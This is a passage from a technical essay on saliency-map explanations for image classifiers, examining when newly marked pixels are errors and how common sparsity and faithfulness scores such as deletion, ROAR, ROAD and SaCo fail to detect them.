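Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups, although the advantage was only two or three points. On single photographs, they significantly outperformed only the LIME group. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how much they trusted the maps. So people's opinion of a map did not show how much it helped them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to set the balance by asking users what they like.

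The study's implications for sparsity are harder to determine. Kares and colleagues treat a low value as more concise on both of the last two rows, but the two scores then rank the three methods in opposite orders, with Grad-CAM the most concise by one and the least concise by the other. The simplest explanation would be that a high "Sparseness" value means a sparser map, as with the Gini coefficient. Grad-CAM would then be the least sparse method by both scores, which fits its broad patches, and people would have done best with the least sparse maps. But the methods differ in much more than sparsity, so even then the patches may have helped for some other reason, such as being easier to match to an object.

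### Letting the user set the weights

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, turn the fourth view into a formula. Their method, Property Optimized Explanations, looks for the scores that minimise

$$\lambda_F L_F + \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_S L_S + \lambda_C L_C,$$

where the user chooses the weights $\lambda$. The four losses are:

- $L_F$, for faithfulness: the squared distance between the scores and the gradient.
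- $L_R$, for robustness: how much the scores differ between similar inputs.
- $L_S$, for smoothness: how much the scores differ between similar features, such as neighbouring pixels.
- $L_C$, for complexity: the sum of the absolute scores, also called the ℓ1 norm.

An auditor might raise $\lambda_F$, and someone in a hurry might raise $\lambda_C$.

Existing methods also make such trade-offs, but with less control. Tadesse and colleagues varied the amount of noise in SmoothGrad on simple functions of three variables and found that this often failed to trade faithfulness for robustness. The sum of the inputs' cubes shows why. The gradient for one input is $3x^2$, and averaging it over noise with standard deviation $\delta$ gives $3x^2 + 3\delta^2$. Every score rises by the same amount, so the map moves away from the gradient while the differences between inputs stay the same. An input at $x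 = 0$ has zero gradient but gets a SmoothGrad score of $3\delta^2$.

Their method covered the whole range of trade-offs on most of these functions, while a rival based on a genetic algorithm left gaps. This result is less impressive because the method minimises the same losses that the comparison measures. The main experiments on photographs leave out the sparsity term. They check that, for ResNet-50, the method explains new images nearly as well as if it had known them in advance, and they show how one photograph's map changes with the weights for robustness and smoothness. The experiments had no human participants, so whether users can pick sensible weights is an open question.

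Tadesse and colleagues remark that nobody can maximise all four properties at once unless the function is linear, with a constant gradient, but even that isn't enough. The five-pixel model is linear, with the gradient (5, 0, 4, 1, 0) everywhere. Using the gradient as the map makes $L_F$ and $L_R$ zero, but $L_C$ is 10, and a blank map would make it 0. The smoothness loss isn't zero either, since the squared differences between neighbours add up to 25 + 16 + 9 + 1 = 51. As these losses define them, faithfulness and sparsity can both be maximised only when the gradient is zero, which means that the model ignores its input.

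So the user always has to give something up, and some choices produce false maps. With only the faithfulness and sparsity terms, the solution is the soft thresholding of the previous section, which can't add a pixel, but the smoothness term can add one. If smoothness gets twice the weight of faithfulness, and each pair of neighbours counts once, the best scores for the five-pixel model are about (3.1, 2.1, 2.3, 1.5, 1.0). At a cut-off of 2, the map marks pixel 2, which the model doesn't use.

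The faithfulness loss does not reveal this. It is about 12.5 for the smoothed map and 17 for the map (5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which leaves out two pixels but assigns no false importance to pixel 1. A user who chose the map with the lower loss would pick the one with the false pixel.

### Whether a preference can excuse a false map

One objection to the fourth view is that it is too permissive. If a map only has to suit its user, a misleading map is fine as long as the user likes it. Three of the nine people whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed rated perceptual correspondence as unimportant. The person who sets the weights also may not be the person who relies on the map. Suppose a bank's model gives an illegal feature a weight of 0.05 and a legal one a weight of 1. With $\lambda_F = 1$ and $\lambda_C = 0.1$, soft thresholding takes 0.05 off each score. The legal feature still scores 0.95, but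 the illegal one falls to 0 and disappears from the map, and the bank could describe its choice of weights as a mild preference for short explanations.

The best reply is that the task should determine how much a map shows, but not whether what it shows is true. The biologist and the method developer can then both get the map they want from one set of scores. The biologist raises the cut-off and the developer lowers it, and neither sees a marked feature that the original scores didn't support. The task can also determine which fact to report, such as the trend instead of the local slope, but the model doesn't use pixel 2 whatever the task is.

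The radiologist was mainly worried about truth in this sense. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero. Boggust and colleagues give the example of an X-ray in which black pixels indicate a fracture. The map would show the fracture as unimportant, and no reasonable preference about map size would justify that.

Some users seem to have good reasons to tolerate false marks. One of the researchers in the interviews never studies single maps, only statistics over a whole dataset, where occasional artefacts average out. This is reasonable as long as the artefacts are random, but if a method marks edges in every photograph whatever the model does, averaging will preserve the error. The scientist who accepts false positives is a different case, because she treats the marked features as candidates to check. This is honest as long as she describes them that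 way and doesn't claim that the model uses every one.

The separation is less clear for omissions, as the misleading zero for glow showed. The task can set the size of the map only if the reader knows what the unmarked pixels mean. Even that isn't enough for the bank's auditor, who can't tell from the note "small weights not shown" whether the illegal feature is among them. The auditor needs that feature's score, however small.

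## When a newly marked pixel is not an error

The containment rule counts every pixel outside the reference set as an error. This is too strict when a model can reach its prediction in more than one way, because a newly marked pixel may be one that the model uses but the reference set omits.

Take a model with three pixels:

$$f = \max(a, \min(b, c)).$$

Every pixel has the value 1 and the baseline value is 0, so the output is 1. The output stays at 1 if we keep only $a$ or only $b$ and $c$ together, but it falls to 0 if we keep only $b$ or only $c$. So {a} and {b, c} are both minimal sufficient sets. Suppose an earlier map marks {b, c} and a sparser one marks {a}. The sparser map has an added share of 1 and an omitted share of 1, the worst possible values for both, but it still describes the model correctly because $a$ alone is enough to produce the output.

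A complete attribution marks all three pixels. Shapley values, for example, average the effect of revealing each pixel over the six possible orders. Revealing $a$ raises the output from 0 to 1 unless $b$ and $c$ are both already visible, which happens in two of the six orders, so $a$ scores 2/3. Revealing $b$ raises the output only in the order $c$, $b$, $a$, so $b$ scores 1/6, and so does $c$. If the reference set is every pixel with a non-zero Shapley value, it contains both {a} and {b, c}, and neither map breaks the containment rule. The apparent error came from using only one of the model's two minimal sets as the reference set.

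Sometimes more than one set is the smallest, so size alone can't determine which to show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with a model's internal parts instead of pixels. Two nodes, A and B, copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the output, and swapping them leaves the model unchanged, so neither size nor accuracy favours one over the other. Changing one node at a time settles the choice. If the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1, which an explanation containing only B cannot reproduce. Only the explanation with both nodes passes every such test.

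In images, an example is the photograph from Lim and colleagues in which either of two dogs is enough for the label. One map might show only the larger dog and a sparser map only the smaller one. The maps would have no pixels in common, yet each would correctly show a part of the image that is enough for the label. To get both dogs into one map, Lim and colleagues' search penalises a mask if the network can still recognise the class in the unmarked part of the image. A mask that shows only one dog is penalised because the network can still recognise the class from the other.

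### How often photographs have several minimal sets

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for minimal sufficient sets in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using the network VGG. They divided each image into 49 patches and called a set of patches sufficient if it kept at least 90 per cent of the network's original confidence. Their most thorough search found two or more sets with no patch in common for 18 per cent of the images. If two sets could share one patch, at least 31 per cent of the images had two or more such sets.

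They also report averages of about two sets per image without overlap and five with overlap, but these don't fit the percentages, which are the more cautious figures. The same search found exactly one set without overlap for 79 per cent of the images, yet the table of averages gives two as the most common number.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, found more. Their program first ranks the pixels by their influence on the prediction. It then gives the network only the pixels inside a small circle, widening or moving the circle until the network predicts the original class, and removes the pixels that aren't needed for that prediction. They ran it on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with the network ResNet50, and Shitole and colleagues' method on the same photographs.

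| Method | Network | Confidence a set must keep | Images with two or more separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shitole and colleagues, own results | VGG | 90 per cent of the original | 18 per cent |
| Shitole and colleagues' method, rerun | ResNet50 | 90 per cent of the original | 30 per cent |
| Chockler and colleagues | ResNet50 | 90 per cent of the original | 48 per cent |
| Chockler and colleagues | ResNet50 | any, if the top class stays the same | 92 per cent |

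The last two rows differ only in how they define "sufficient", and the share of images with several sets nearly doubles. So the measured frequency of redundant evidence depends on that definition. But even the lowest figure is too high to assume that a new pixel is false just because an earlier minimal set didn't contain it.

The number of sets also depends on the network. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) compared 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet images. The average number of minimal sets per image ranged from 6.8 for ResNet50 to 12.6 for LeViT-256, a transformer that had learned from a convolutional network. These sets must overlap, since 12 separate sets of five or six patches would need at least 60 patches and there are only 49. They call a network "disjunctive" if any of several small sets is enough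 for a confident prediction, and "compositional" if it builds up its confidence from many parts, so that losing one part lowers its confidence only slightly.

To measure the second tendency, they removed patches from the minimal sets and counted the smaller combinations that still kept at least half of the original confidence. They found about 300 per image for ResNet50 and about 7,300 for the transformer Swin-T. With a network like Swin-T, which patches a minimal set includes depends heavily on the 90 per cent threshold, because many sets fall just short of it. A small change in the threshold could therefore add pixels to the map or remove them, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

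A second set can reveal something missing from the first. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". Two of the minimal sets contain part of the racket, each with a probability of about 0.23. A third shows part of the player's shorts, with a probability of 0.25. If the reference set were one of the racket sets, the shorts would count as added pixels, even though a developer would most want to see them. But as with other masked images, this doesn't prove that the shorts mattered in the full photograph.

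Shitole and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from seeing several minimal sets. They drew a graph that starts from up to three of these sets and shows how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed. Sixty students saw either this graph or a heat map, then judged which of two partly covered versions of a photograph the network would classify more confidently. On average, they got 8.6 out of 10 right with the graph, 5.3 with Grad-CAM heat maps and 5.4 with I-GOS heat maps. Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) suggests that the heat maps may have misled people into concentrating on a single explanation.

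That is plausible, but the graph also had the advantage of showing the network's confidence for combinations of patches much like those in the questions. Other participants, who saw the minimal sets without the rest of the graph, did significantly worse than those who saw all of it, so the extra sets were only part of what helped.

### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant pixels

Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, offer a way to separate harmless new pixels from false ones. They use a strict kind of sufficiency, in which a set of features must guarantee the class whatever values the other features take. If $\mathbb{A}$ is the collection of all minimal sets of this kind for one input, a feature is

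- necessary if it is in every set in $\mathbb{A}$,
- relevant if it is in at least one,
- irrelevant if it is in none.

In their example, a classifier has four features that can each be 0 or 1. It gives class 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, if features 1 and 4 are both 1, or if features 3 and 4 are both 1, and class 0 otherwise. The input is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the class is 0. Fixing features 1 and 3 at 0 guarantees this class, because each of the three conditions requires one of them to be 1. Fixing features 1 and 4 at 0 also guarantees it. These are the only minimal sets, so feature 1 is necessary, features 3 and 4 are relevant, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

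If one map marks {1, 3} and another marks {1, 4}, feature 4 is an added feature but not a false one. If the other map marks {1, 2}, feature 2 is false. The repaired rule is that an added pixel is an error exactly when it is irrelevant, or in symbols

$$S \subseteq \bigcup_{X \in \mathbb{A}} X.$$

This is still a containment rule, but the reference set is now every relevant pixel instead of the pixels in one earlier map. The rule can exclude a pixel only if the sets in $\mathbb{A}$ are minimal. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) points out that, without this condition, one could claim that the set of all features explains the prediction, which would make every feature relevant.

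A feature can be irrelevant to a prediction without being a dummy, a feature the function never depends on. Feature 2 is not a dummy, because it decides the class when feature 1 is 1 and the other two are 0. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, call a feature "useful" if changing it alone would change the class of at least one possible input. Feature 2 is therefore useful to the classifier but irrelevant to this prediction. The repaired rule is stricter than the dummy axiom in this respect, and it suits a map of a single image better.

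A rule against newly marked pixels can be too strict for someone who wants a complete map. Capdevielle and Cifuentes mention the criticism that Shapley values can be non-zero for irrelevant features. In Huang and colleagues' example, feature 2 has a Shapley value of 1/12 if the hidden features take the values 0 and 1 at random. This score makes sense because a value of 1 for feature 2 favours class 1 whenever feature 1 is also 1, so feature 2 is weak evidence against the prediction. Marking it is wrong if the map should show what guarantees the class, but not if the map should show everything that pushes the output up or down.

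The five-pixel model, $f = 5x_1 + 4x_3 + x_4$, raises a similar problem. Suppose each pixel can range from 0 to 1, all five are 1, and the model predicts a class when its output reaches a threshold.

| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Necessary | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | {1}, {3, 4} | none | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 5 |
| 6 | {1, 3}, {1, 4} | 1 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 5 |
| 9 | {1, 3} | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 |
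| 10 | {1, 3, 4} | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 5 |

At a threshold of 9, pixel 4 is irrelevant to the class, although it adds 1 to the score at every threshold. A map explaining the class shouldn't mark it, but a map explaining the score may. Pixels 2 and 5 are irrelevant in every row, so marking them is an error in either map.

Relevancy also depends on which values the other pixels can take. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. For example, if $b$ and $c$ in the three-pixel model were always equal, $b$ alone would guarantee the output and {b, c} would be redundant. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, though seldom exactly equal.

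Chockler and colleagues argue that images have no such constraints, because covering a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels of its eye, and a partly covered photograph is still a valid image. This is a good argument for letting whole regions vary independently, but it is less convincing for single pixels, since letting each one take any colour mostly produces images that look like static.

### The cost of deciding relevancy

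Deciding whether a single pixel is necessary is easy. Huang and colleagues prove that a feature is necessary exactly when all the other features together are not sufficient. So one can test a pixel by changing it alone to each of its other possible values and checking whether the class ever changes. For a grey-scale pixel with 256 levels, this takes 255 runs of the network. Capdevielle and Cifuentes also conclude that necessity can be decided efficiently, even for neural networks. The test isn't much use on photographs, because changing one pixel seldom changes the class, so often no pixel is necessary.

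Relevancy is much harder to check because it requires searching for a minimal set that contains the pixel, and there can be an enormous number of minimal sets. Chockler and colleagues give the example of a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. If an image has 10 pixels and all are green, any five of them form a minimal set, so every pixel is relevant but none is necessary. There are 252 such sets, and an all-green image with 50 pixels has about 126 trillion.

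Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevancy is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature can never lower the class. For neural networks, they show that it is no harder than the class $\Sigma_2^P$. Roughly, this means it can be decided by searching for a set of pixels and, for each candidate set, searching for values of the other pixels that would change the prediction. They leave open whether relevancy is that hard for networks, but they cite a proof that it is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for rules like the one in their example, which list several combinations of conditions and need only one combination to hold. A small ReLU network can compute any such rule, so relevancy is also $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for networks, at least when the inputs are 0 or 1.

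In practice, their method worked on logic circuits with 183 to 513 features. The average time per feature was below 25 seconds on every dataset, and the slowest case took about 16 minutes. Even at 20 seconds per pixel, checking every pixel of a 224-by-224 image would take about 12 days. A deep network also lacks the structure that made these circuits manageable.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) goes further by calling such strict explanations unsuitable for image classifiers, because they are effectively computable only for monotonic or linear models. This is slightly overstated, since Bassan and colleagues computed such sets for traffic signs, though only on small networks and for tiny changes to the pixels. Finding one such set is also much easier than deciding relevancy for every pixel.

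We can sometimes show that a suspected pixel is relevant without listing the other minimal sets. Huang and colleagues prove that if a set is sufficient, but stops being sufficient when we drop one pixel, then every minimal set inside it contains that pixel, so the pixel is relevant. If the set remains sufficient, the test is inconclusive. In the three-pixel model, dropping $a$ from {a, b, c} leaves a sufficient set, although $a$ is relevant.

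The proof requires the strict kind of sufficiency, which is hard to check for a network. The conclusion can fail with a fixed baseline. In the earlier model $f = 2x_1 - |x_2 - x_3|$, with a threshold of 2, removing pixel 2 from the sufficient set {1, 2, 3} makes it insufficient, but the only smaller sufficient subset, {1}, doesn't contain pixel 2.

For photographs, the practical substitute is to compute several sufficient sets against a fixed baseline and use their union as the reference set. Chockler and colleagues' program takes about 15 seconds per image. A new pixel inside the union is probably harmless, but the sets may include a few pixels that the prediction doesn't need, since *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that a related program, ReX, produces only approximately minimal sets. A new pixel outside the union may or may not be an error, because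 the search may have missed a set.

### One image or its neighbourhood

A map can also gain a pixel because it describes how the model behaves around an image, not just at that image. Suppose a model's output contains the term $\text{ReLU}(x - 1.2)$ and the pixel $x$ has the value 1. The term is zero there and stays zero for small changes, so the gradient is 0. If SmoothGrad's noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, the noisy pixel passes 1.2 whenever the noise is more than one standard deviation above its mean. The gradient is 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest, so the average is

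$$P(1 + \varepsilon > 1.2) = 1 - \Phi(1) \approx 0.16,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If we mark every pixel with a non-zero score, SmoothGrad marks this pixel and the raw gradient doesn't.

Both maps are correct, but they measure different things. The raw gradient shows that a tiny change to this pixel would not change the output for this exact image. SmoothGrad measures how strongly the output responds to the pixel on average across noisy versions of the image. That average depends on the noise level. It is 0.02 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.34 when the standard deviation is 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.1, the pixel would be unmarked at the smallest of the three noise levels and marked at the other two.

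Lim and colleagues argue for explaining the neighbourhood, because similar images should have similar maps. For example, raising the pixel in the ReLU term from 1.15 to 1.25 makes the raw gradient jump from 0 to 1, while the SmoothGrad score, with noise of 0.2, rises only from 0.40 to 0.60.

Something similar happens in the three-pixel model. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.99$ and $c = 1.2$, the gradient is non-zero only for $a$. When $b$ rises to 1.01, it is non-zero only for $b$. The two maps mark different pixels, although the images are almost identical. When all three pixels are 1, the noise puts them in a random order, and with enough noisy copies SmoothGrad gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These are again the Shapley values, though the match depends on this model using only maximums and minimums.

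Averaging over a neighbourhood can still mark a pixel wrongly. If 1 is the brightest value a pixel can have, no real image activates $\text{ReLU}(x - 1.2)$. The score of 0.16 then comes entirely from pixel values that cannot occur, so the added pixel is an error. If pixel values can go up to 2, the same score describes something the model might do on a real image.

Two maps can also differ because they explain different outputs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* applies the same mask search to three outputs of one network: the probability of a class, a vector that summarises the whole image, and the vectors for its separate patches. The masks cover different parts of the same photograph. An added pixel is therefore evidence of an error only if both maps explain the same output and were made with the same allowed changes to the image.

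## Whether the usual scores notice an added pixel

An added pixel is an error if the model doesn't use it, but a reader can't tell that from the map. Researchers usually support a new kind of map with a sparsity score and a faithfulness score. The common sparsity scores can't reveal an added pixel. Most faithfulness scores get worse when a map marks an unused pixel, but often only slightly, and some can improve.

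### Sparsity scores

The Gini index compares the scores with each other after sorting them from smallest to largest. If $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(n)}$ are the sorted scores of $n$ pixels, all non-negative, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_i (2i - n - 1)\,a_{(i)}}{n\sum_i a_{(i)}}.$$

Soft thresholding turned the gradient of the five-pixel model, $f = 5x_1 + 4x_3 + x_4$, into the map (2, 0, 1, 0, 0). Its sorted scores are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, so its Gini index is (2 × 1 + 4 × 2)/(5 × 3) = 0.667. The map (0, 2, 0, 0, 1) has the same sorted scores and so the same index, although it marks only the two pixels that the model doesn't use.

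The ratio of the largest score to the mean is 2/0.6 = 3.33 for both maps. Entropy first turns each score into a share of the total, $p_i = |a_i|/\sum_j |a_j|$, and then computes

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

which is low for a sparse map. It is 0.64 for both maps. All three measures stay the same however we rearrange the scores, so they contain no information about which pixels have the high ones.

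Reporting more than one sparsity score adds little. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ranked twelve kinds of map by the Gini index and by entropy. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.94 and 1.0 on all three combinations of network and image collection.

Effective complexity is different because it runs the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* defines it as the smallest number of top-ranked features that keep the expected error below a bound, averaged over likely values of the other features. If we set the other features to 0 instead of averaging, and use a bound of 2, the map (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) needs two pixels, because pixels 1 and 3 together give 9 out of 10. The map (0, 2, 0, 0, 1) needs four if we break ties by position, because pixels 2 and 5 rank ahead of pixels 1 and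 3 but contribute nothing.

An unused pixel worsens the score by one point here only if it ranks above the place where the count stops. The map (5, 2, 4, 1, 0) also needs only two pixels, so its false score for pixel 2, which ranks third, has no effect. The "minimum subset" score in *Explaining What Machines See* counts how many top-ranked pixels one must remove before the prediction changes, so it has the same limitation.

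Stassin and colleagues use the same name, effective complexity, for a cruder measure, the number of scores above a threshold. By this measure the two maps are again equal, with two pixels each.

### Deletion and insertion

The most common faithfulness scores are deletion and insertion, which come from the work on RISE. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the steps:

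1. Rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. For deletion, replace them in that order with a baseline value. For insertion, start from an empty image and put them back in that order.
3. After each step, record the probability of the class.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels changed and measure the area under the curve.

A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area. The five-pixel model has an output instead of a probability, so we can measure the area as a share of the full output of 10. With a baseline of 0, removing pixels in the order 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 gives outputs of 10, 5, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and an area of 0.22. Moving the unused pixel 2 up the ranking makes the area larger:

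| Place of pixel 2 in the ranking | Deletion area |
|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.22 |
| Third | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.32 |
| First | 0.42 |

An unused pixel raises the score by the share of the output that remains when the test reaches it, divided by the number of pixels. On a 224-by-224 photograph, that is at most 0.00002. A false patch of 1,000 pixels at the top of the ranking would add about 0.02 if removing it did not change the prediction. The gap between Grad-CAM and soft local completeness in the experiment by Haddad and colleagues was about twice as large.

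The area can't show what kind of mistake a map makes either. It is 0.24 if we remove pixel 3 before pixel 1 and leave the unused pixels until last, which only puts two used pixels in the wrong order. It is also 0.24 when pixel 2 is in third place, which puts an unused pixel above a used one.

Insertion gives no extra information in this example. Because the model is linear, inserting a pixel raises the output by as much as deleting it lowers it, so the two areas always add up to 1. On real networks, the two scores can rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size of a single saliency method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A finer grid, which gives a sharper map, improved the deletion score, while a coarser grid improved the insertion score. A researcher who reports only one score is therefore partly choosing how spread out the winning map will be.

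*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* points out that both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. Soft thresholding keeps that order, so it can change the scores only by creating ties. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much thresholding to apply.

### How the baseline changes the result

In the five-pixel model, putting pixel 2 first raises the deletion area by 0.20 when the baseline is 0. With a baseline of 0.5, each removal has half the effect, so the increase is 0.10. With a baseline of 1, removal does nothing, so every map has the same area.

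A baseline can also make an added pixel look useful. Suppose we subtract $6\,\text{ReLU}(0.5 - x_2)$ from the model's output. Pixel 2 has a value of 1, so this term is zero and stays zero until the pixel falls below 0.5. But setting pixel 2 to black lowers the output by 3, which is more than removing pixel 4 does. Marking pixel 2 would therefore improve a map's score under deletion with black and worsen it under deletion with mid-grey.

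Researchers often use different baselines for the two tests. *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (2019) used grey for deletion but a blurred photograph for insertion, because the shapes of pixels inserted into a blank image would bias the model. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion partly because the baseline probably distorts insertion more.

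*Poly-CAM* (2022) also uses blur, but warns that both tests probably still create images unlike the network's usual inputs. It treats looking at the map as the gold standard and the scores as no substitute. This is bad advice for finding added pixels, because a map that neatly covers a dog will look right even if the network used only the dog's ears.

The same problem affects scores that compare a map with a box a person drew around the object. *Explaining What Machines See* lists several of these scores under fidelity. Such a score rises when the map includes a pixel on the object that the model didn't use, and falls when it includes a background pixel that the model did use.

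### Retraining and realistic filling

One remedy for the unnatural images is to train a network on them, as Kim and colleagues did after removing the highest-scoring pixels. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues call this kind of test ROAR (remove and retrain) in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). A large loss of accuracy counts in the maps' favour.

Since the new network has seen the baseline value during training, that value should matter less. But the test no longer measures what the original network used. Suppose pixel 1 alone determines the class, pixel 2 is always a copy of it, and the original network uses only pixel 1:

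| Pixels the map marks | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| {1}, which is correct | 100 per cent |
| {2}, which is false | 100 per cent |
| {1, 2}, which has an added pixel | 50 per cent |

After pixel 1 is removed, the new network learns to use its copy, pixel 2, so the correct map looks worthless. If the map also includes pixel 2, which the original network doesn't use, the remaining information is removed too and the map gets the best possible ROAR score. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are rarely exact copies, but they are similar enough to cause the same problem to some extent.

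If an added pixel carries no information about the class, it lowers a map's ROAR score only by taking the place of a useful pixel. The positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the class, which would make a good map look worse. This may have happened in the retraining experiment by Carter and colleagues. ROAR also requires many rounds of training. It evaluates a method as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular map has an added pixel.

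ROAD (remove and debias), the test on which SEAMS did well, avoids the retraining by estimating the removed pixels from the surrounding ones. This reduces the influence of an arbitrary colour but doesn't solve the problem of copied pixels. If pixel 1 is estimated from pixel 2, removing pixel 1 alone changes nothing. Removing both can change the prediction, so the map with the added pixel again scores better. Plain deletion with a fixed colour would avoid this error, because removing pixel 1 alone would affect the output.

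As the shorter SEAMS runs suggested, ROAD is also a poor test of very small maps, because it keeps a fixed share of the pixels. An unused pixel among the low-ranked ones that fill this share worsens the score only if it takes the place of a useful one.

### Removing groups separately

After deletion has removed the top 90 per cent of an image, it can't measure the separate effect of the remaining 10 per cent. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, therefore proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo, which removes each group of pixels from a fresh copy of the image:

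1. Rank the pixels and divide them into $K$ groups of equal size.
2. Add up the scores in each group to get $s_i$.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, and record how far the network's confidence falls.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If the higher-scoring group causes at least as large a fall as the other, count the difference $s_i - s_j$ as positive. Otherwise count it as negative.
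5. Add up the signed differences and divide by the sum of their absolute values.

SaCo lies between −1 and 1. For the map (0, 2, 0, 0, 1), with each pixel as its own group and a baseline of 0, the comparisons between unused and used pixels add up to −9. The comparison between pixels 2 and 5 adds 1, because neither affects the output and the published algorithm counts a tie as a success. SaCo is therefore −8/10, or −0.8.

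An older score, which Tomsett and colleagues call faithfulness, also removes pixels one at a time. It is the correlation between each pixel's score and the fall in output when only that pixel is missing. We can now compare the scores on five maps of the same model, averaging over the possible orders wherever deletion has to break a tie:

| Map | Marked at a cut-off of 2 | Gini index | Deletion (lower is better) | Correlation | SaCo |
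|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 4, 1, 0) | {1, 3} | 0.56 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) | {1} | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 1 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | {1} | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 1 |
| (5, 2, 4, 1, 0) | {1, 2, 3} | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| (0, 2, 0, 0, 1) | {2} | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.72 | −0.80 |

The last map is completely wrong, and it does badly on all the faithfulness scores. The third and fourth maps are a harder test. The third omits two pixels that the model uses but adds none, while the fourth adds pixel 2. The fourth does better on both deletion and correlation, so someone who relied on them would choose the map with the false pixel. The third does better only on SaCo, and by a small margin.

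SaCo's advantage is smaller on a photograph. With ten groups, each contains about 5,000 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, so a few hundred unused pixels in the top group will rarely change which of two groups has the larger effect. The number of groups also affects how methods compare. On ImageNet, increasing it from five to 20 lowered the score of Transformer-MM, a method that combines attention weights with gradients, from 0.60 to 0.37, but raised that of ATTCAT, another attention-based method, from 0.32 to 0.36.

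SaCo can also fail because of the baseline. In the five-pixel model, the mean value of the image is 1, so replacing pixels with the mean changes nothing. Every comparison is a tie, and every map gets a perfect score of 1, including the completely wrong one. Exact ties are unlikely in a real network, but replacing areas close to the mean colour will still have an artificially small effect.

### How reliable the scores are

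Tomsett and colleagues tested the scores on four saliency methods, using a small convolutional network with 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and all 10,000 test images. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which finds outlines in the image without using the network.

They measured deletion by the average fall in the network's confidence over the first $L$ removals,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle,$$

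where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and the angle brackets mean an average over images. They removed either the highest-ranked pixels first, where a large fall is good, or the lowest-ranked first, where a small fall is good. They replaced pixels with either the mean of the data or random colours.

When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first if removed pixels were replaced with the mean, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, ranked first if they were replaced with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the order of the methods was roughly reversed, with the edge detector among the best and the gradient multiplied by the input last.

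The edge detector's success is worrying, because its map would be the same for any network. Tomsett and colleagues explain that the detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those with the mean destroys little information. When they replaced all the pixels along an edge with the mean, the outline often remained visible. Because the test partly measured how well the replacement hides a shape, it could also make a map that correctly marked edges look wrong.

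They then ranked the saliency methods on each image and measured how well the rankings agreed across images, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48 with the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, and 0.37 without it. For the correlation score, alpha was never above 0.18.

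Low agreement between images doesn't necessarily mean the score is unreliable, since one method may be better on some photographs and worse on others. The reversals are stronger evidence against the scores, because only the removal procedure changed while the maps and the network stayed the same. Tomsett and colleagues tested a single network and claim only that these scores can be unreliable.

Wu and colleagues found a similar problem on three vision transformers and three image datasets. They compared ten saliency methods with random maps, in which each pixel's value was drawn from a uniform distribution. On four existing scores, the random maps did about as well as the advanced methods, and sometimes better. In one photograph of a linnet, removing the top 30 per cent of pixels lowered the network's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by an advanced method, by raw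 attention weights or at random.

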